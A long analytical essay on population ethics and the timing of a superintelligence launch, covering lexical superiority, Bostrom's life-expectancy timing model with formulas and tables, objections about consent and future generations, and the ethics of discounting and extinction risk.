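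How damaging this is depends on why no amount of the lesser good can match the greater one. Suppose *T* years at quality *q* are worth *q* × (1 − exp(−*T*/40)), which is the bounded curve multiplied by quality. Years at quality 10 can then be worth up to 10 in total, and years at quality 9.9 up to 9.9. So 185 years at quality 10 are better than any number of years at 9.9, which makes the first good weakly superior to the second. But for a life of the same length, moving from the first to the second loses only 1% of the value. A long series of losses like this can lead from Haydn to the oyster without a large drop at any step. If Haydn's days are a million times as good as the oyster's, his 77 years are worth about 850,000, while the oyster's life is worth less than 1 however long it lasts.

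Someone who accepts a ceiling can therefore accept the result too. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that the result could be taken either as an argument against superiority or as a sign that superiority need not be a radical difference in value. In their earlier paper *Millian Superiorities*, they show that the break between neighbours must be a case of weak superiority but need not be a case of strong superiority. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses their result to defend similar views about suffering, according to which no amount of mild pain is as bad as a certain amount of terrible pain.

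Griffin cannot use the ceiling, because he says the lesser good keeps its full value however often it is repeated and still never adds up to the greater one. On his version, one small step down in quality must cause a very large loss of value, and he needs to say which one. A reader of *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* suggests the point at which the creature stops being aware of itself. Losing self-awareness would differ in kind from having a slightly duller day, so the step would not really be small. But the reader concedes that the point is vague, and self-awareness might fade as gradually as the quality of music does.

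The post also has a shorter argument, adapted from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Making each of Haydn's days slightly better, then adding trillions of years in which every day is barely good, seems to improve his life. If this new life lasts about 77 trillion years, an oyster that lives equally long has a million times the total and average well-being, spread more equally from day to day. The post concludes that the oyster's life is better than Haydn's new life, and therefore better than his original one.

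The same reader rejects the last comparison, and Parfit would have to reject it too. The comparison depends on the total, average and spread of well-being being enough to settle which life is better. But the improved Haydn life still contains 77 years of composing and friendship that the oyster never has. Anyone who thinks those years have a value that mild pleasure cannot match will deny that the three numbers are enough.

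Huemer also argues that people's intuitions about such cases are unreliable, because a million years and a billion years feel much the same when people imagine them. His example is folding a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times. Most people guess that it would be less than a hundred feet thick, but the answer is about 18 million miles. His argument is a good reason to distrust a feeling that 77 million years as an oyster is too few. It is weaker against people who think that the oyster lacks something no length of time would supply.

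Most people accept small risks of small losses for chances of small gains. Larry Temkin argues that anyone who does this consistently must also accept a risk of a huge loss for the chance of a small gain. In *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find a flaw in his argument but say a better proof is possible, though they are less sure what to conclude from it. If that proof works, anyone who refuses to risk her life for any small benefit must give up one of its assumptions.

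Superiority is a weak objection to Bostrom's own gamble, since the 1,400 years he describes would be at least as good as life now. If those years offered higher goods that are impossible today, superiority might even be a reason to take the risk. It matters more when an optimiser could get a very long future by making life dull.

### The full cup

Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but years beyond that add little to anyone's life. It resembles the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which gives people who would otherwise die young a stronger claim to treatment because they would miss out on a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be longer too, but the full cup view would still put the threshold at about seventy.

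On the strictest version, a 30-year-old who would otherwise live to seventy should accept no risk for a longer life unless it would also be a better one, because she would be risking 40 valuable years to gain worthless ones. Someone already past seventy would have little to gain or lose from the gamble.

Bostrom argues that people who hold this view confuse age with the problems that usually come with it. Old people today often have several illnesses at once, and many are lonely or in pain, so extra years may appeal to them less. That does not show that extra years would lose their value for someone with a young body whose friends and family would also live for centuries.

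He adds that even now, many people in their eighties want to go on living. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, interviewed 414 patients at four American teaching hospitals. They asked each patient how much time in excellent health would be as good as a year in their current state. The average answer was 9.7 months. Only 31% rated their current quality of life as excellent or very good, but 69% would give up no more than one month of the year to be in excellent health. Another 6% would have preferred two weeks or less of excellent health to a year as they were.

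The people who would have made decisions for the patients tended to underestimate the patients' answers, a fifth of them by at least three months. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up about two weeks less on average than before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41% of the original group would have given up no time, although 21% of the patients were in pain at least half the time. Tsevat thought the likely explanation was that people adapt to conditions they would once have considered unbearable.

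The sample probably leans towards people who wanted to live, because the researchers left out patients in hospice or psychiatric care and anyone who could not manage the interview. Older Americans may be more willing to trade time for better health. Ayalon and King-Kallimanis (2010), in *Trading years for perfect health*, report that respondents in a national survey valued 6.86 years of perfect health as much as 10 years of imperfect health. They would therefore give up 31% of their time, compared with 19% for the hospital patients. Part of the gap may come from the questions, because the national survey used a period of ten years and the hospital study used one year.

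Neither study tested whether a year at 84 is worth as much as a year at 34. The hospital patients' answers are evidence against the idea that later years are worth nothing, since people who saw no value in more time should have traded it readily for better health. Even a small value would raise the risk worth accepting in Bostrom's gamble. If the 30-year-old would live another 1,400 years, 1,360 of them would come after she turned 70. If each of those were worth a hundredth of an earlier year, she should accept a risk of death of up to 25%, and if each were worth a tenth, up to 77%.

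## Bostrom's model of when existing people should accept a risky life extension

The 97% limit comes from a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. People could also wait, since a few more years of research might make the launch safer. But during the wait, some people would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how long people alive now should wait if they want to live as long as possible. He compares them to a patient with heart disease, who can have a dangerous operation now or hope for a safer one later while the disease gets worse.

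Bostrom counts only people who already exist. He writes that the results do not by themselves support any policy, because nobody fully controls the date and attempts to change it would have other effects.

### The formula

Before the launch, everyone faces the same constant death rate, *m*₀ = 1/40 per year, so a person can expect to live 40 more years. After a successful launch, the rate drops to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. Safety research lowers the chance of failure from *p*₀ today to *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years. If research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a 5% yearly reduction gives *r* ≈ 0.0513.

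Somebody alive today can then expect to live for

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) × 1/*m*₁

more years if the launch happens at time *t*. The first term is the expected number of years before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

The best date is where waiting slightly longer gains as much as it loses. Setting the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero and writing *p* for the risk at that date gives

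*m*₁ + *rp* = *m*₀(1 − *p*)

The left side is the gain from waiting, as a yearly rate and as a share of the 1,400-year prize. It consists of the ordinary life people enjoy in the meantime (*m*₁, since one year is 1/1,400 of the prize) and the fall in risk (*rp*). The right side is the loss from people who die waiting for a launch that would have succeeded. Solving for *p* gives the risk at which to launch:

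*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

The best delay is the time the risk takes to fall from *p*₀ to that level:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the risk is already at or below that level, the best delay is zero. If research achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the acceptable risk is 97%, as in the simple choice between now and never.

The table applies the formula to several starting risks and rates of progress.

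| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | launch now | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 21.3 years | 10.2 years | 4.8 years |
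| **Risk at which to launch** | 69% | 32% | 10% | 3% |

Very fast progress means a short wait because the work is soon done. Very slow progress can also favour an early launch because waiting achieves little. For example, if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, a year of research cuts it by half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die.

The result therefore depends heavily on *r*, but as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Gan considers a regulator who caps the monthly chance of catastrophe instead of maximising expected years of life. In one scenario, an AI developer has to cut the danger of its final model to 1/57 of what it would otherwise be. That takes at least 17 months even if all the developer's computing power goes to safety research, and at least 34 months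 if the research is half as productive. Under a cap, less productive research always means a longer delay, whereas in Bostrom's model it can mean launching at once and accepting the danger.

### A worked case

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 0.0243/0.0763, or about 32%, which takes 8.8 years. About 80% of the people alive today would still be alive then, and the launch would have a 68% chance of success. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.68 by 1,400 gives about 766 expected years, and the wait adds about 8, for a total of 774. Launching today would give 700 expected years, and never launching would give 40.

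The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during the wait. At 2.5% a year, 22% of the people alive today would die within ten years. The actual figure is under 8%, because most people are young and will die later. If remaining lifespans were instead spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, the average would still be 40, but this change alone would roughly double the best wait, to about 16 years, and the risk at launch would be about 22%.

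### Why the years before launch matter so little

The years before the launch supply only about 8 of the 774 expected years and have similarly little influence on the best launch date. At the best date in the worked case, waiting another year at the current rate would gain each survivor about 23 expected years from lower risk and 1 year of ordinary life, but would lose about 24 from the chance of dying first. If ordinary life before the launch had no value, the best wait would be 8.2 years instead of 8.8.

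Improving life after the launch has the same effect as lowering the relative value of life before it, so it can't shorten the wait by more than those seven months. If later life is twice as good as life now, the best wait is 8.5 years, and if it is ten times as good, 8.3 years. A longer lifespan changes little for the same reason. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that in a November 2026 interview, Bostrom called 1,200 to 1,400 years perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". But even a million years would reduce the wait only to about 8.2 years, because a longer or better life makes a successful launch more valuable but also makes it more important that the launch succeeds.

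The years people would live without a launch matter much more when the possible gain is small. If a successful launch raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the best wait in the same case would be about 30 years, and the risk at launch would be 11%.

Under this objective, people still have a strong reason to stay alive until the launch. If life expectancy without superintelligence were 80 years instead of 40, the best wait would rise from 8.8 to about 19 years. Bostrom also considers a case where people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years now, so a launch in 50 years might make sense. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though it could change the best date more than most of the factors he models in detail.

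An optimiser with this objective would therefore fund treatments that keep people alive until the launch, but would put little value on how well they live in the meantime. Doubling the quality of those 8.8 years would add the equivalent of about 8 years, or 1%, to the total of 774.

### Discounting, quality and curvature

Bostrom then adds a discount rate, a difference in quality of life before and after the launch, and the power curve for length of life. His equations give these results for the worked case.

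| Version of the model | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 3% discount rate | 15.3 years | 23% |
| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| 3% discount rate, later life ten times as good | 5 months | 49% |
| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good, power curve | 9.1 years | 31% |

Discounting shrinks the prize. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of undiscounted life, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Success then offers less than twice what people already have, so they should take less risk for it. The formula for the best wait is the same as before except that the discount rate, *ρ*, joins *m*₀ and *r* in the numerator:

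*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If later life is much better, however, discounting can bring the launch forward. When later life is twice as good, a 3% discount rate cuts the best wait from 8.5 years to 5.7, because an impatient person wants the better life to start sooner. In this case, discounting switches from delaying the launch to hastening it when later life is about one and a half times as good as life now.

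The quality of later life also matters more once there is a discount rate, but at a 3% rate the acceptable risk in this case never rises above 52%, however good that life is. If the risk today were 80%, people should wait at least eight and a half years even for an infinitely good life.

The power curve delays the launch because it reduces the difference between a short life and a very long one. Bostrom finds that this makes people more cautious without changing the overall pattern. In the table, it raises the best wait from 5.7 to 9.1 years but still allows a 31% chance that everyone dies.

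### Pausing once the system exists

In the model so far, research reduces the risk by the same percentage every year. Bostrom thinks progress would probably be fastest just after developers have built a system they could launch. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and could use its abilities in their own work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and then very slow progress indefinitely.

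A short pause once the system is ready can greatly increase life expectancy. Suppose the risk at that point is 30%. If research cut it by 5% a year, launching at once would be best under the basic model, because 30% is below the 32% threshold. But if the first year of testing halved the risk and progress then returned to 5% a year, the best pause would be exactly one year. The risk would fall to 15%, and life expectancy would rise from 980 years to about 1,160.

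In many of Bostrom's scenarios, people also do best by reaching this stage sooner than they otherwise would, so that the fast progress starts earlier. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on someone being able to stop a finished system from being used, and on progress speeding up at that point.

Tests can also reveal how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, Bostrom supposes that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by another 20%, and its chance of failing equals its current risk. At the first test the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. Deciding in advance how to respond to test results is then better than fixing a launch date.

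Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong in practice. Work might move to less careful developers or to secret military projects. Computing power might also build up and make later progress more sudden. He considers a pause by the leading developer relatively safe, because it ends once competitors catch up. An international ban could last longer, but he worries that it might become permanent.

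### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date varies from person to person. With the same 50% risk, falling 5% a year, someone with a remaining life expectancy of 10 years should want a launch today. Someone with 20 years left should want to wait about six months, and someone with 60 years left nearly 15 years. Sick and elderly people may not live to see a safer launch, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose.

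Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off, as prioritarians do, would bring the launch forward. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, and so have less time to wait.

The case for waiting depends heavily on who counts as worse off. If having lived fewer years makes somebody worse off, the young get more weight, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects this measure. He imagines two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and Bostrom doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for being younger. The full cup view also favours waiting, because on that view the young have the most to lose.

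Bostrom gives priority to people who are badly off before the launch. A prioritarian could instead give priority to those whose lives turn out worst. This version would give more weight to catastrophe, because a failed launch would leave billions of people with very short lives. Like a value curve that bends more sharply, it would push the launch later.

### The certain death of 97%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in the model could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. The model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. In both cases each person has a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years, so the simple model ranks both slightly above never launching.

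Yet most people would be appalled by a plan to kill about 7.8 billion people so that 240 million could live for centuries. Critics add that anyone who cares at all about future generations should consider the gamble even worse than the plan, because the plan's survivors could have descendants. If the plan is appalling and the gamble is worse, nobody should accept the gamble.

Bostrom has replied that the 97% limit only shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not whether the risk is acceptable. His later versions include some of what the simple one leaves out. He has also suggested two ways the plan might be worse than the gamble. Killing randomly chosen people may be different from letting technology progress, even if the consequences are equally good. The plan would also give people very unequal lives, and some egalitarians object to that even if everyone starts with the same chance.

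These differences weaken the claim that the gamble must be worse than the plan. But the first difference is doubtful if someone deliberately launches a system they believe has a high chance of killing everyone, because that goes beyond letting technology progress. Accepting the second means counting it in the gamble's favour that everyone would be equally dead if it failed.

The later versions have the same problem. Discounting and the power curve change how much risk is acceptable, but each person still has the same prospects under the plan as under the gamble, so the two still have equal value. In the worked case, a 32% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to the certain death of about 2 billion of the 6.4 billion people from today's population who would still be alive. An objective that adds up each person's expected years can't explain why people object so much more strongly to one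 than the other.

### Consent and actual preferences

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a launch should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in order to live to 1,000.

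Haggstrom offers no survey to support that guess. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This suggests that most Americans would reject a launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone. It does not show how much risk they would accept for a much longer life, and Americans are a small part of the population whose consent Haggstrom wants.

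Bostrom has answered a similar complaint with the surgery example. A patient can use a calculation of the risks and still make the final decision. Similarly, a calculation about superintelligence can be useful no matter who decides. He also expects the process that settles the matter to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is worth asking how people should try to influence it.

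That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't address the demand for consent. A patient who refuses surgery affects mainly herself, whereas a launch exposes everyone to the risk, including those who refuse. Even if everyone wanted only to live as long as possible, somebody with 10 years left and somebody with 60 would disagree about when to launch. A majority vote would settle the date, but some people would still face a risk they had good reason to reject.

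Haggstrom also calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks it would let Bostrom argue for a fast launch and then, when challenged, say that he was only working out what one view implies. Some press coverage treated the calculation as advice. According to the headline of *Arriscar a extinção para viver 1.400 anos?* (2026), in Brazil's Exame, Bostrom thinks the risk of AI is worth it, although the article limits the conclusion to people alive now. Bostrom has conceded that readers may use the paper this way.

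### Future generations

Bostrom has said that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct or endorse it overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and that studying the parts separately is useful. This is a reasonable approach, but the best date is very sensitive to the part he leaves out.

In the worked case, if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years instead of 8.8. The risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%, and they would still expect to live for nearly 700 years. The first few extra years of waiting reduce their life expectancy only slightly because it changes slowly around the best launch date.

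If future people count fully, the wait can be much longer. Bostrom cites an earlier model by Binder that weighs the risk of a launch against the risk that something else ends civilisation first. In that model, the reason not to wait is the risk to civilisation, which is likely to be far lower each year than any one person's risk of dying. If the risk to civilisation were 0.1% a year and the future after a successful launch were extremely long, the best wait in the worked case would be about 64 years, with a risk at launch of 2%.

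For existing people in the worked case, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about seven months at the best date. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated that on the impersonal view the same reduction would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

### Running the model again each year

If people recalculate the best wait every year, it might seem that they would never launch. New people replace those who die, so average life expectancy may still be 40 years each time they run the model. If the model gives a wait of three years today, it might give three years again next year.

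That does not happen in the basic model as long as the risk falls on schedule. In the worked case, the risk after one year is 47.5% and the best remaining wait is 7.8 years. After five years, the risk is about 39% and the wait is 3.8 years. The acceptable risk stays at 32%, so the remaining wait shrinks by exactly the time passed.

If safety research stalls, the result depends on whether people change their forecast. Suppose the risk is still 50% after a year. If they still expect it to fall by 5% a year, the model will again give a wait of 8.8 years, and will keep doing so as long as they repeat the mistake. But if they conclude that the risk will fall by only 1% a year, the acceptable risk rises to 69% and they should launch immediately, so the news that safety research is failing would be a reason to launch sooner.

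Bostrom describes two other ways a launch could be put off indefinitely. One is that people often discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future. He compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. In the worked case, the acceptable risk is 23% at a discount rate of 3% a year but only about 2% at a rate of 100%. Someone who applied the higher rate only to the coming year could plan to launch next year, then find the risk unacceptable when the time came.

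The other involves a change in who decides. A 30-year-old is unlikely to die in the next decade, so she may prefer to wait until she is much older. By then, other 30-year-olds may be in charge and prefer to wait for the same reason. The basic model leaves this out because its death rate is the same at every age. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent an endless delay, but he worries more about such a delay if a single developer or an international body controls the date.

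## Discount rates and the chance of surviving

In Bostrom's timing model, a 3% discount rate shrinks a life expectancy of 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33. Discounting has a far larger effect on a future of a billion years. Without it, the asteroid search was worth about 27 million life-years and the bednets about 18 million. An annual rate of one in a billion, too small to notice over a lifetime, reduces the search's value to about 17 million life-years, less than that of the bednets.

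### Dividing an endless future

Suppose the same amount of good arrives every year forever, and *δ* is the discount rate. Good that arrives *t* years from now counts for exp(−*δt*) of its full value. The whole future is then worth as much as 1/*δ* undiscounted years, and the first *T* years account for 1 − exp(−*δT*) of that total.

| Discount rate per year | Worth of the whole future | Share held by the first 100 years | Weight of a benefit in 1,000 years |
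|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 years | 95% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 9.5% | 37% |
| One in a million | 1 million years | 0.01% | 99.9% |

All three rows describe the same future at different discount rates. At 3% a year, one life now outweighs about 10¹³ lives in 1,000 years. An optimiser using that rate would let everyone alive in 3026 die to save one person today, even if the population had grown a thousandfold. At one in a million a year, the next century makes up a ten-thousandth of the total value. With no discounting, any finite period makes up a 0% share of the value of an endless future.

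A 3% rate is also a poor way of favouring people alive now, because it favours the next few decades. A baby born today will probably live past 60, but her sixtieth year counts for only about a sixth as much as her first.

### Is later welfare worth less?

Much of the everyday case for discounting concerns money. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey distinguished discounting money from discounting enjoyment. Somebody who can lend at 5% has reason to treat £100 today and £105 next year as equal, but this gives her no reason to think next year's happiness matters less. Money also does less for people who already have plenty, so a pound left to richer descendants may do less good than a pound spent today.

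*Pure time preference* means giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later. Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Parfit examines six arguments for a social discount rate and concludes that each appeals to something that only roughly correlates with the passage of time. Distance in space also correlates with morally important facts, since people usually live near their families and fellow citizens, yet nobody proposes discounting an act's effects by a fixed percentage per yard.

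One of Parfit's examples is deaths from escaped radiation. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year outweighs several hundred million deaths in 400 years (Parfit says over a billion, which is a little high). Someone who expects a cure within 400 years should predict fewer deaths from a later leak, but any deaths that did occur would be as bad as deaths next year.

He treats compensation the same way. Providing for a child whom a policy will harm in 20 years costs less than providing for one it will harm next year, because the money can grow in the meantime. If nobody will pay compensation, perhaps because nobody can tell which birth defects the policy caused, there is no saving, and the later harm matters as much as the earlier one.

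### Demands on the present

Refusing to discount can require great sacrifices from people alive now, as Ramsey's calculation shows. He asked how much of its income a nation should save if later enjoyment counts in full. His rule was that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of one more pound of spending, should equal the gap between the highest attainable enjoyment and the present level.

In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Living on the other £200 gives it 3 units of enjoyment, 5 short of the maximum of 8. An extra pound spent at that level adds about a sixtieth of a unit, so at that rate the £300 saved is worth 5 units, which equals the shortfall. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. He had assumed that the nation lasts forever, and he thought his most serious omission was the possibility that wars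 and earthquakes might destroy its savings.

The people who sacrifice for future generations may also be the poorest. Because investment produces more than it costs, adding up everyone's welfare favours saving for generations who would be richer anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives this as a reason to consider discounting, but it also describes an economy that depends on a resource that can run out. In that economy, the best plan under any positive discount rate has consumption falling towards zero in the long run, while without discounting it has consumption rising indefinitely. Drawing on the economist Tjalling Koopmans, the entry recommends checking how a discount rate would affect each generation in a range of plausible economies before settling on it.

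Parfit replies that people who worry about excessive sacrifice should limit the sacrifice itself. Suppose a government can spend the same money to prevent either a disaster that would kill 1,000 people in 10 years or one that would kill a million people in 300 years. At a 3% annual discount rate, the million deaths count for only as much as 167 deaths in year 10, so the government would prevent the smaller disaster. The discount rate reduces the weight of later people even when helping them requires no extra sacrifice.

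Another defence appeals to special relationships. Most people think parents may put their own children first, and a generation might care more about its grandchildren than about remote descendants. Parfit replies that this concern should stop shrinking at some point, since it is hard to see why the sixteenth generation should matter less than the fifteenth. He also denies that special relationships excuse grave harm. Even if a government may favour its own citizens, it should not move nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead.

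In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen (2022) responds to these objections. He finds other limits to what he calls discounting for kinship, but thinks they largely disappear when a decision concerns the whole world, as with climate change. In a talk, he traces the idea to economists, perhaps first to Kenneth Arrow.

If Parfit is right that concern levels off, discounting for kinship does little to stop a very long future from outweighing the present. Suppose the weight on later welfare falls by 3% a year until it reaches 1%, after about 150 years, and then stays there. A billion years at 1% would count as much as 10 million years at full weight, while the next century would count as much as about 32.

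### An allowance for extinction

The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, gave later generations almost the same weight as the present one, reducing it by 0.1% a year only because humanity might become extinct. If the chance of extinction stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

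Economists often discount climate damage at several percent a year, and the choice of rate has large effects on policy. An article from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, attributes much of the volatility in estimates of the social cost of carbon (the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide) to differences in discount rates. A rate of 0.1% gives the future much more weight than those rates do, but it still makes all of future time worth only 1,000 years, which cuts the value of the asteroid search from 27 million life-years to 27.

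*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a similar allowance, for outcomes that a decision-maker's model leaves out. The resulting discount rates are probably lower than the ones people actually use, but they would still weaken the objection that caring about the future demands too much.

A discount rate's allowance for extinction risk has to follow the evidence about that risk. If most of the danger lies in the next century, the rate should be high now and low afterwards. Parfit notes that predictions do not become less reliable by a fixed percentage each year. An optimiser that has already multiplied each outcome by its probability has to leave the allowance out, or it will count the same risk twice.

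### Uncertainty about the rate

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) shows that someone who cannot decide between two discount rates should average the weights that the rates produce rather than the rates themselves.

In the next table, the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%. The last column shows the constant rate that would produce the same average weight.

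| Years from now | Weight at 0.1% | Weight at 3% | Average weight | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 74% | 87% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 48% | 0.74% |
| 1,000 | 37% | almost 0 | 18% | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | almost 0 | 0.0023% | 0.11% |

Averaging the rates themselves would give 1.55%, and a benefit in 1,000 years would then get about a millionth of the weight in the table. The higher rate soon contributes almost nothing to the average weight, so the equivalent rate falls towards the lower one. Even if the lower rate had only a 1% chance of being correct, the equivalent rate would be 0.56% at 1,000 years and would eventually approach 0.1%.

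Weitzman was writing about future returns on investment, which nobody can predict over centuries. His result requires the differences between scenarios to last. If interest rates always returned to one known average, the uncertainty would matter much less. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to measure the effect, but the data did not show whether rates drift indefinitely or return to an average. Britain and France have nonetheless adopted declining discount rates, as Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) report in *Declining Discount Rates*, where they consider whether the United States should do the same.

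Ramsey had warned that a rate which falls with time would bring generations into conflict. If his contemporaries used a higher rate for the first fifty years only, they would compare enjoyment in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would compare the same two years at the higher one. Weitzman's declining rate is less open to this objection because it comes from ignorance about the future economy. People in 2000 would know more about the economy of their time, so they would have a good reason to revise the plan.

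The same averaging applies to the chance of extinction. Suppose humanity's hazard rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in a million a year. Its expected future is then the average of 1,000 years and a million years, or about 500,000 years. Averaging the hazard rates instead would give about one in 2,000 a year, and an expected future of only about 2,000 years.

### Worth one century at most

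David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a high risk of extinction usually makes reducing that risk less valuable, even though reducing it may seem more important when extinction is more likely.

His simplest model assumes that each century is worth *v* if humanity survives it, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

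*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20%, the whole future is worth four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all those after it, which comes to *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth

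*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on *r*. When *r* is high, the cut prevents more extinctions on average, but humanity can expect correspondingly less time afterwards. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

Cutting this century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. A cut from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while a cut from 2% to 1% is worth half a century. Lowering the risk in every century also helps surprisingly little. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently reducing it by a tenth, to 18%, is worth five-ninths of a century.

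Thorstad then supposes that later centuries are worth more than this one. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

| Value of a century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
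| Grows with the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

The last row could describe a civilisation that settles space in every direction at a constant speed. Even then, the very large values appear only when the risk is low. Growth by a constant percentage would be an exception, because value that grew by 25% or more every century would offset a 20% risk per century, and the sum would be infinite. Thorstad thinks such endless growth is implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

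Even one century of life for 8 billion people contains 800 billion life-years. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If humanity faces a one-in-six risk every century, surviving this one is worth six centuries, so the spending is worth about 48 million life-years. The same money would buy about 15 million life-years through bednets. AI safety still does about three times as much good, compared with 40 trillion times as much on Greaves and MacAskill's highest estimate of future lives.

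### If the danger passes

The limit of one century depends on the risk staying high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control that power, and that those that survive become much safer.

Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to *s*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

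*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is never more than *v*. The second is the added chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. If the danger ends with this century, *N* is 1 and the formula simplifies to *fv* × *r*/*s*. If the risk is one in six this century and one in a million per century afterwards, removing this century's risk is worth about 167,000 centuries.

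The next table shows the value of removing all of this century's risk, again measured in centuries and with the present risk still at one in six.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 167 | 81 | 33 | 1 |
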